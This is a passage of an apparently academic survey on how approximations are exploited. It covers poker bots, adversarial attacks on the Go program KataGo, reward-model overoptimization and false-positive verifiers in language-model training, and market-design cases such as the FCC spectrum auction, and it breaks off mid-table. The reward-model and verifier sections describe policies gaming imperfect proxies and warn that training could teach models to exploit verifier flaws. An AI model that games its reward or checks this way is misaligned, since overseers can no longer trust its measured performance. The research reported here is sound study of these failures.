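No-limit hold'em allows bets of any size and has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for an exact calculation. Programs of the mid-2010s therefore solved a smaller game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with a simple method called local best response:

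1. After each of the program's actions, use its known strategy and Bayes' rule to update the probability of every hand it could hold.
2. For each possible bet, calculate the expected winnings if the program either folds at once or both players check and call until the end.
3. Choose the best action, or fold if none has a positive value.

This method won between 3,302 and 5,062 mbb from each of four programs, more than four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Two of the four had come second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship, where fewer than 24 mbb separated the top three.

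Grouping hands caused most of the losses. Local best response won 4,789 mbb from the 2014 version of Hyperborean using only bet sizes that the program's strategy covered, so missing bet sizes can't explain that result. Missing bet sizes also caused large losses, though. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that did not group hands but whose strategy covered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. A perfect opponent restricted to those actions would win 90 mbb from it, but local best response won 2,403 mbb using 56 bet sizes.

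A poor result for the attacker is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit. Against the program that distinguished every hand, local best response lost 536 mbb when it could use only the four planned actions, although a perfect opponent would have won. The result also depends on when the method starts making its own betting decisions. It won 619 mbb from the 2013 version of Hyperborean when it started in the first round, and 5,062 mbb when it checked and called for the first two rounds. Researchers still use the method, for example to evaluate a no-limit strategy in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026).

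### Re-solving part of the game safely

A program can reduce these errors by computing a rough strategy for the whole game before play, called a blueprint. During play, it then computes a finer strategy for the part of the game it has reached, called a subgame. This second step is difficult because the best strategy in a subgame depends on what the opponent could have earned in other parts of the game.

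*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin that only the opponent can see. The opponent can either sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it shows heads and losing $0.50 if it shows tails, or let the program guess the side. If the program guesses, the opponent loses $1 when the guess is right and wins $1 when it is wrong. The program does best by guessing heads 25 percent of the time, which holds the opponent to an average of zero.

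Suppose the blueprint has the program guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeit $1. The opponent can then average $0.50 by selling heads and playing tails. Trying to improve the blueprint in the obvious way, by assuming that the opponent has followed its own part of it, makes the program more exploitable. Under that assumption, heads is 60 percent likely whenever the opponent plays, so the program always guesses heads. The opponent can now sell heads, win $1 with every tails and average $0.75.

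Safe re-solving adds an opt-out to the calculation. For each side of the coin, the imagined opponent can decline to enter the subgame and take the most it could have earned there against the blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. The program could always keep the blueprint, against which the opponent can't earn more by entering the subgame than by opting out. A solution therefore can't give the opponent more than the opt-out for either side, so exploitability can't rise. To stay within both limits, a program that never forfeits must guess heads between 50 and 75 percent of the time.

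These limits rule out the unsafe strategy, but they also rule out the best one. Brown and Sandholm therefore replace the opt-out values with estimates of what the opponent would earn against the best strategy available to the program. In the example the correct values are $0.50 and −$0.50, and the only guess that satisfies both is heads 25 percent of the time. For games like poker, where all actions are public, they prove that a version of this method has an exploitability of at most

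best achievable by changing only the subgames + 2Δ,

where Δ is the largest error in any estimate. This has the same form as the 2ε bound and also requires a uniform error. If the estimates are bad, the program can end up more exploitable than its blueprint.

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in a shortened form of no-limit hold'em, with blueprints that sorted hands into 200 or 30,000 groups:

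| Method | 200 groups (mbb) | 30,000 groups (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 284 | 41 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 66 | 397 |
| Safe re-solving | 180 | 23 |
| Estimated opt-outs | 53 | 30 |
| Estimated opt-outs that allow for error | 50 | 11 |

Unsafe re-solving beat the provably safe method in most tests, but it made one good blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. A developer who tested it only on the coarse blueprint would not have seen this risk.

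Re-solving also helps with bets that the blueprint didn't plan for. Earlier programs treated such a bet as if it were a similar planned one. In a test game with one unplanned bet size, a program that did this was exploitable for 1,465 mbb, and re-solving after each unplanned bet reduced that to 119 mbb. Brown and Sandholm used these techniques in Libratus, which beat four top professionals by 147 mbb over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Neither result shows how much a perfect opponent could win from Libratus, because the match tested it only against those four players and the exploitability figures come from smaller games.

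### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, so researchers look for weaknesses by training opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, and it could query KataGo's neural network but not see the weights.

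Training the first adversary took 0.13 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary. This one got KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

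This cyclic attack won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the attack took 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate is 10 percent. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting KataGo's errors rather than by playing well.

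People can exploit the weakness too. One of Wang's coauthors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a professional the win. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to replicate.

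KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the defended program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and the other was a new program that used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network.

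| Defense | Attack | Attack's training cost, as a share of the program's | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 5% | 512 | 81% |
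| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, a mistake a human player would not make, and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

The attack on the transformer shows that convolutional networks aren't the sole cause of the weakness, but it took more compute than training the transformer itself. The separately trained attack on the nine-round program won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 positions per move, so the defense did make attacks harder.

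Defending against a known attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, and the final defender beat all the earlier attackers. But it had no guarantee against a new attack, just as a robust plan whose uncertainty set contains only past errors has no guarantee against new ones. It was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 percent of its games to the original KataGo when both used the same amount of search.

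Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself and may never meet the positions that expose its errors. *GARIP* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation, from training new opponents against frozen programs in Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex. Keeping a program close to a running average of its past strategies made it harder to exploit where ordinary self-play cycled through strategies, but not where self-play was already stable.

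Newer Go programs combine convolutional and transformer networks. ResTNet, the subject of *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), alternates blocks of the two kinds. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust to a set of cyclic positions than a similar convolutional network, but still vulnerable. According to KataGo's training log, its first official release with transformer support came out in July 2026, and transformers joined its main training run in August. No attack on these networks appears to have been published yet, but that is weak evidence that they are safe. The original KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players had studied its games, before a trained adversary revealed the cyclic weakness in 2022.

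In both poker and Go, high average strength did not predict worst-case loss. Poker programs within 24 mbb of one another each lost thousands of mbb to a simple exploiter, and a Go program far above human level lost to an adversary that amateurs can beat.

### What a zero-sum game leaves out

These measurements rely on having two players with exactly opposed interests. With three or more players, even an equilibrium strategy can lose, as Maugin and Cazenave (2025) point out in *SpinGPT*, their paper on a language model for three-player poker.

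Safe re-solving also loses its guarantee in multiplayer games. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a program changes its move, which takes 1 from one opponent and gives 1 to another but leaves its own payoff the same. Before the change, no player could gain by changing its own move. Afterwards, the first opponent can gain 1 by doing so. A check on that opponent's payoff misses the problem because the gain only restores its original payoff.

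Li and Huang prove a conditional guarantee. Let the gap be the most that any single player could gain by changing strategy alone. Re-solving raises it by at most

A + ε + M + Θ.

A is how much the program could have gained in the subgame by improving on its blueprint, and ε is the part of that gain that re-solving misses. M is how much more the opponents could earn in the subgame than the blueprint allowed them, summed over all opponents. Θ is an upper bound on the effect of changes in the players' total payoff, and is zero if that total is fixed.

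In three-player versions of two small poker games, re-solving without this check raised the gap by more than a small tolerance in 80 percent of updates in the first game and 12 percent in the second. A program that kept its blueprint whenever the bound exceeded the tolerance avoided every harmful update. It still accepted 41 percent of the updates from the standard re-solving method in the first game and 86 percent in the second.

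Adversarial training is harder to use as a test in cooperative games. In a zero-sum game, an adversary that lowers the program's score raises its own, so a real opponent might want to make the same moves. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that in a cooperative game, the same training can produce a partner that sabotages the game at its own expense. No strategy does well with such a partner, so the test can't identify which strategies are robust. A useful test of a cooperative system must therefore assume something about what the other players want, which the rules of a zero-sum game already determine.

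## Experiments with reward models and automatic verifiers

There are no rules for scoring a chatbot's answers exactly, and paying people to judge millions of them costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized a policy's answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

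### True reward rises and then falls

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the proxies learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the base policy. The gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

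- Best-of-n sampling: d · (A − B·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (A − B·ln d)

A and B are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. With a larger B, the proxy's errors cancel the gains sooner. The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = A/(2B) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

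For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. If the gold score peaked at 100 draws, Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula for that score implies that the gain would fall to zero at about 5 million draws. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data led to higher peak gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

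In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping early. This fits the theorems on why the penalty is too weak, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

### Newer models and more comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They studied how the highest achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for this.

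They varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 draws. These peaks were nearly linear in √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, a line in ln M explained 99.0 percent, and a line in M explained 57.1 percent. The smallest proxy's results therefore barely distinguish the two logarithmic formulas, but tests on the larger proxies favored √(ln M).

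Aouad and colleagues also derive this pattern from a simple model in which true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

gain in true value ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve is only moderately above average. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 takes 500 times as much data but raises this limit by only 37 percent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

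The formula suggests that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of M. They can't use it to locate their own peak, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find each peak. The paper also cites Rafailov and others (2024), who found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Best-of-n on problems with known answers

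Huang and colleagues tested their chi-squared penalty on problems with known answers, so they didn't need a gold model. One test used GSM8K, a set of about 1,000 grade-school math problems. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem from each base policy and scored them with four open reward models. The table shows how much accuracy changed relative to the base policy when each method could use up to 8,192 answers per problem. The weak reward model is OpenAssistant's, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the strong one is ArmoRM, the largest of the four.

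| Base policy | Weak model, best-of-n | Weak model, penalized | Strong model, best-of-n | Strong model, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weak reward model, accuracy under best-of-n rose for small n, then eventually fell below the base policy's. With the strong reward model, best-of-n did at least as well as the penalized method, and clearly better for Mistral-7B. On one typical problem that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so more draws could only help on that problem. When a reward model doesn't overrate any answers, the penalty just makes the method too conservative.

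The penalized method's accuracy stayed essentially level or kept rising as n grew, but avoiding any decline usually required tuning the penalty's weight. With a very small weight and few draws, the method sometimes accepted no answer. The researchers then used the best-of-n answer, which caused a small dip in accuracy.

The comparison in the table favors the penalized method because Huang and colleagues used its best penalty weight but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block point out that when n is also tuned, best-of-n mostly did better in these experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of draws needed. Block was an author of both papers. The result fits the theorem that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues also tested the methods on 128 open-ended questions, where answers differ in quality by degrees,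 but the test was too small and noisy to distinguish them.

A simpler change is to choose among the n answers at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) report that this also reduces over-optimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

### What measured tails reveal about errors

Very large, rare errors might explain these declines. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They first had both models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Then they had Starling score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, which are closer to the text a reward model scores in practice.

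The OpenAssistant model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the Llama text each roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also used a search algorithm to find text that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring text it found was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama. Best-of-n needs about 1.7 million draws to reach that divergence. This policy's average score would be only 0.026 higher, so the search found no sign of the enormous scores at low KL divergence that a heavy tail would allow. However, the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and 16,000 random samples would have a 98 percent chance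 of missing a flaw that occurs once in a million outputs.

Even a perfect measurement of the scores would not reveal the errors, because a heavy tail in the error can cancel a heavy tail in the true value. Suppose one answer in 10,000 gives advice so harmful that its true value is −10,000, and the reward model gives it an ordinary score of 0.5. The error is then 10,000.5, but the scores look normal. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual and regard light-tailed scores as strong evidence of light-tailed errors. This inference is reasonable when true values vary little, but less so when a few outputs can cause a disaster that the reward model doesn't recognize.

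Scores alone also can't show whether errors are independent of true value. The theorems on independent errors with sufficiently light tails imply that true reward should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors depend on true value. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models.

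The GSM8K results show that for at least one reward model, the OpenAssistant model, the error depended on whether an answer was right. If it hadn't, right answers would have exceeded any given score at least as often as wrong ones, so picking the highest scores could never have pushed accuracy below the base policy's, however heavy the error's tail. But best-of-n with this model pushed accuracy well below that level for all four base policies, so the model must have overrated some kinds of wrong answer. Kwa and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant model of the same size and design and found no heavy tail.

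### False positives in automatic verifiers

Developers often replace the reward model with an automatic verifier, such as a program's unit tests or a checker that compares final answers. The simplest way to use one is resampling, which means generating answers until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied resampling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much more thorough tests to judge whether the answers were correct.

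One task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Rerunning those tests can't expose the error.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the effect of such false positives. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, t the probability that a right answer passes, and f the probability that a wrong one does. Then a = t·p is the probability that an answer is right and passes, and s = a + f·(1 − p) is the probability that any answer passes. If the system generates N answers and submits a random one of those that pass, it submits a right answer with probability

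(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so success can't exceed a/s, the share of passing answers that are right. If right answers always pass and 5 percent of wrong ones do, the formula gives:

| Answers generated | Easier task (p = 20%) | Harder task (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 78% | 8% |
| 100 | 83% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 83% | 17% |

In this model, unlike in best-of-n with a reward model, more attempts never lower the success rate, but they can increase the harm from wrong answers. After 100 attempts at the harder task, the system almost always submits something, and it is wrong 83 percent of the time. If a wrong submission does four times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 80 percent likely to be right.

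Stroebl and colleagues found that at this cost ratio, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. Easy tasks usually produce a passing answer within a few attempts. Later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where a larger share of passing answers is wrong. At higher cost ratios, the best number of attempts can be zero.

They also found that weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. Some models couldn't match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited resampling, because GPT-4o's solutions were right more often than those models' passing solutions.

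Iyengar found an apparently opposite pattern in f, the share of wrong solutions that pass. On HumanEval, f was 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because f is a share of wrong solutions, while the earlier finding concerns the share of passing solutions that are wrong. If a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and a strong one 90 percent, these values of f imply that about 12 percent of the weak model's passing solutions are wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong model's.

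The increase in f matters for safety because developers may measure a verifier's errors on one model and then use the verifier on a better one. In this case the better model's wrong solutions passed about 20 times as often. In Iyengar's data, 16 of 19 reward models with a fixed passing score also passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate passing score for each model so that 90 percent of its right answers passed, but unit tests can't be adjusted this way because they have no passing score.

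### Random noise and systematic errors

The harm a false positive does also depends on whether it would happen again if the same answer were rechecked. Suppose a policy is right 30 percent of the time, right answers always pass, and wrong ones pass 10 percent of the time. If the system checks each answer once, at most 0.30/(0.30 + 0.07), or 81 percent, of the answers it submits will be right. This limit is the same whether the wrong answers pass by luck or because of a flaw in the verifier.

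In training, it matters whether the verifier's errors are random or consistent. If each wrong answer has a 10 percent chance of passing whenever it is checked, it earns an average reward of 0.1 while a right answer earns 1, so enough training can bring the policy close to 100 percent accuracy. If instead one wrong answer in ten always passes, those answers earn as much as right ones. Strong optimization with a KL penalty then leads to 81 percent accuracy, because it raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. Other training methods could do worse, since a policy that gives only wrong answers that pass would also earn the maximum reward.

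Experiments suggest that reward models can tolerate a good deal of random noise. Aouad and colleagues repeated their study with random labels, 33.6 percent of which differed from the gold model's choice. The peak gold score still grew roughly as √(ln M), though the fit was slightly looser, explaining about 95 to 96 percent of the variation. Their theory supports this result, because a reward model can average over many comparisons. However, the noise was fairly mild, since a label was most likely to be wrong when the two answers were almost equally good, where a mistake matters least. The noise was also in the reward model's training data, not in a verifier that rewards a policy directly.

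Using several judges does not remove the systematic errors they share. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the verdicts of eight language model judges on them. A third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. If each judge had independently accepted wrong answers half the time, only about 15 percent would have been accepted by six or more.

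Asking more judges therefore helped on some problems and not on others. The table compares a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Effect of nine verdicts instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 5% more | 25% fewer |
| Right answers accepted | 3% more | 7% more |
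| Change in success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

Majority voting amplifies the judgment that most judges share, whether right or wrong. On GPQA, most wrong answers were accepted by only a minority of judges, so voting filtered them out. On MATH-500, a majority accepted many wrong answers, and additional verdicts tended to repeat the mistake. Iyengar proves that extra verdicts lower the limiting success rate on a problem, as the number of candidate answers grows, exactly when they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Nine verdicts lowered this limiting rate on 61 percent of the MATH-500 problems.

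Choosing the answer with the highest score is not generally more reliable than using judges' verdicts. Choosing by one score that combines many weak verifiers gave the right answer on 86 to 93 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81 percent for the judges. On GPQA it gave the right answer on only about 43 percent, less than a single judge's verdict. As the number of candidates grows, success comes to depend only on how many of the highest-scoring answers are right.

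Stroebl and colleagues expect false positives to cause problems in training too. Developers often train reasoning models on solutions that passed a verifier, and any flawed solutions among them could teach a model to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. They didn't test this.

### When the "true" reward is another model

A gold model makes it easy to measure regret and to repeat an experiment under many conditions. It shows how much a policy loses when it optimizes an imperfect copy of a known objective. It can't reveal errors that it shares with the proxy. If both models score long answers too highly, training will make answers longer and the experiment will record the higher gold score as an improvement.

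Proxies are especially likely to share such errors when they learn from the gold model's labels. In Gao and colleagues' study, the gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different families, but the proxies still learned to reproduce the gold model's preferences, including any that people would reject. A method that fails to prevent over-optimization in this setting probably won't prevent it when human judgment replaces the gold model. Success in this setting is weaker evidence that a method would work with human judgment, which could differ from the proxy in ways that the gold model doesn't.

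Stroebl and colleagues' work on unit tests shows that the choice of ground truth can hide a verifier's errors. If they had used the original HumanEval tests as both the verifier and the ground truth, every passing solution would have counted as correct, and they would have found no false positives. The more thorough tests they used as ground truth can also miss flaws, so the real number of flawed solutions may be higher.

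Huang and colleagues checked only final answers on GSM8K. This avoids the need for a gold model, but it gives full credit to a policy that gets the right number through faulty reasoning. They expect that their method might compare differently with best-of-n if the test also graded the reasoning.

Sriraman and Block question whether open-ended tasks have a numerical true reward, since people usually compare answers rather than score them. A gold model gives every answer an exact score, so an experiment can report a loss of half a standard deviation even where human preferences would support only a ranking.

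## Observed cases in markets and public leaderboards

In markets and public rankings, firms with money at stake choose how hard they optimize, whereas researchers make that choice in laboratory experiments. Cases from these settings show that exploitation happens and how it works, but not how common it is, because approximations that nobody exploits are rarely studied.

### A spectrum auction that tolerated unsolved problems

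Between March 2016 and April 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran its "incentive auction", in which it bought licenses from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to mobile carriers. The stations that kept broadcasting had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, 2017) reports 2,993 US and Canadian stations and about 2.7 million constraints on the channels that pairs of stations can use. Checking whether a given set of stations fits is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, any algorithm will take too long on some cases.

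The three advised the FCC on the design. They rejected a VCG auction partly because they couldn't find the best assignment for the whole country even with weeks of computing. With the approximations they could compute, a station's VCG price might have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. The FCC instead bought licenses as follows:

1. It quoted each station a high opening price. A station that declined stayed on the air.
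2. In each round, software took the remaining stations one at a time and looked for a way to fit each one into the available channels alongside all those staying on the air.
3. If the software found a way, the FCC lowered the station's price. The station could accept the lower price or leave the auction for good, in which case it kept broadcasting and received nothing.
4. If the software proved that the station couldn't fit, or found no answer within a minute, the price stopped falling and the station stood to sell at that price.

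If the carriers' bids didn't cover the cost, the FCC left more channels for television and resumed the auction. In the first stage, the stations would have cost $86.4 billion, while the carriers offered $23.5 billion. The auction closed in its fourth stage.

Counting an unsolved check as "no" can waste money. Suppose a license is worth $6 million to its owner, and the software runs out of time when the price is $10 million, even though the station would have fit. The FCC then pays $10 million. With a better solver, the price might have stopped at $7 million, or it might have fallen below $6 million and the station would have stayed on the air. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) describes both kinds of loss, overpaying for a station and buying one unnecessarily. Counting unsolved checks as "yes" would have been far riskier, because the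 FCC could have promised stations channels that didn't exist.

The owner profits from this mistake but can't cause it. The software runs its check before the auction processes the station's bid, and a station still in the auction has accepted every earlier price, since its only alternative was to leave. Once it leaves, later prices don't affect it. The owner therefore does best to stay while the price is above $6 million and leave once it falls below, however often the software fails. Leaving earlier gives up a possible profit, and staying longer risks a sale at a loss. *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* adds that in auctions of this type, even a group of single-license owners can't all gain by coordinating false bids.

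*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) describes the software, which ran eight algorithms in parallel. In simulated auctions, the software solved 96 percent of the harder checks within a minute, compared with 80 percent for the best standard solver. Most checks were easy, because the station could take a free channel without any other station moving. The next table covers all checks in simulations of the whole country. The greedy checker never moves other stations, and picoSAT is a standard solver.

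| Checker | Checks solved | Payments to stations | Value of broadcasting lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FCC's software | 99.90% | 1 | 1 |
| picoSAT | 99.77% | 1.50 times as much | 1.43 times as much |
| Greedy | 98.03% | 3.55 times as much | 2.85 times as much |

Solving two percentage points fewer of the checks more than tripled the cost, so an error that gives bidders no reason to lie can still be very expensive. In a smaller simulation around New York, where the researchers could compute the VCG outcome exactly, the FCC's design lost about 5 percent more broadcasting value than the optimum and paid stations 24 percent less than VCG. All these figures come from people involved in the design, who assumed honest bidding.

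In the real auction, the FCC paid $10.05 billion to 175 stations and sold licenses for $19.8 billion, which left more than $7 billion for the US Treasury after expenses. According to Gary Epstein of the FCC, 145 of the 175 stations agreed to go off the air without receiving another channel.

Even with every check solved, honest bidding was not guaranteed to be a station owner's best strategy. The owner of several stations might gain by keeping one out of the auction to raise the price of the others. Stations could also accept a smaller payment to move to a less desirable channel, and *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* notes that this option left them without an obviously best strategy. Only 13 percent of bids to move to the better of the two lower bands succeeded, so some stations might have done better by bidding for such a move earlier than an honest comparison of prices would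 suggest.

### Trading against a later correction

In European electricity markets, participants can change the size of the approximation error. The day-ahead market sets one price for a whole zone, as if power could flow freely within it. If the resulting schedule would overload a line, the grid operator corrects it through redispatch, which means having plants behind the bottleneck produce less and plants beyond it produce more. Europe's energy regulators (CEER, 2024) warn that rational participants will eventually exploit the difference between the two stages, a strategy known as increase-decrease (inc-dec) gaming.

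Suppose customers in the south of a zone need 2,000 megawatts (MW), and the line from the north can carry only 800 MW. The north has 1,000 MW of plants that generate at €30 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The south has plenty of capacity at €50, so the zonal price is €50. If everyone bids honestly, the northern plants sell 1,000 MW and the operator must cut 200 MW. Each MWh the northern plants don't generate saves them €30, so they will pay the operator up to that much for it. The operator buys the replacement in the south at €50, so the correction costs it 200 × €20, or €4,000 per hour.

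Suppose a 100 MW plant that costs €60 per MWh to run is added in the north. With an honest bid, it would sell nothing at the zonal price of €50. Its owner instead offers the power at €0, sells 100 MWh at the zonal price, and then offers to pay the operator €31 per MWh to be released from generating it. The operator accepts because the other northern plants offer only €30. The owner earns €1,900 per hour for generating nothing, and the operator's bill rises to €5,900. The same plants generate the same amounts as before, so the entire €1,900 is a transfer to the owner.

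*(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance* (2022) describes this strategy in Italy's zonal market and explains that it works because a plant's own day-ahead offer helps determine how much redispatch the operator needs. Hirth and Schlecht show in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets* (2020) that the strategy doesn't require market power. It can also distort investment. In the example, someone could profit from building an expensive plant behind the bottleneck and never running it.

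Germany avoids this incentive by basing redispatch payments on costs instead of bids. *Zonal vs. Nodal Pricing* (2024) explains that the compensation leaves plants indifferent to redispatch. The owner in the example would have to hand over the €60 it saved per MWh, losing €10. Cost-based payment works only if the operator knows the plant's true costs. Another remedy is to set separate prices on the two sides of the bottleneck. The northern price would then be €30, and the expensive plant could not sell at a profit.

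California, one of the historical cases that Hirth and Schlecht collected, created a market with two zones after liberalizing electricity in 1996–98 and used market-based redispatch within each. According to the Hertie School's summary of their work, inc-dec gaming usually led to a change in market design or intervention by regulators. The cost of gaming is hard to isolate because the operator sees only the total redispatch bill. In the example, the operator would need to know that the extra plant's true cost was €60 to work out that €1,900 of the €5,900 came from gaming.

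### Power schedules that are almost optimal

Many US grid operators decide centrally which power plants to switch on the next day. Finding the cheapest schedule takes too long, so operators use a nearly optimal one. Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997), in *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, compared such schedules in a model with 17 plants. Total costs were almost the same, but individual plants' profits differed greatly. The researchers warned that plant owners might misstate their costs to influence which schedule the operator's software chose.

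*Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) repeated the comparison with actual offers from 276 New England plants. An older scheduling method gave 11 schedules that cost 0.5 to 1.8 percent more than the optimum. In each, at least 109 plants earned a different profit than in the optimal schedule, with profit measured against the costs stated in their offers.

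Newer software gets much closer to the optimum, and Sioshansi and colleagues tested whether that solves the problem. In a more detailed model, the software found 38 successively better schedules before reaching the best one, which was worth $10.9 million to buyers and sellers together. Five of the 38 show how profits changed along the way:

| Schedule | Shortfall from the best total | Average change in a plant's profit, per MWh | Largest change, per MWh |
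|---|---|---|---|
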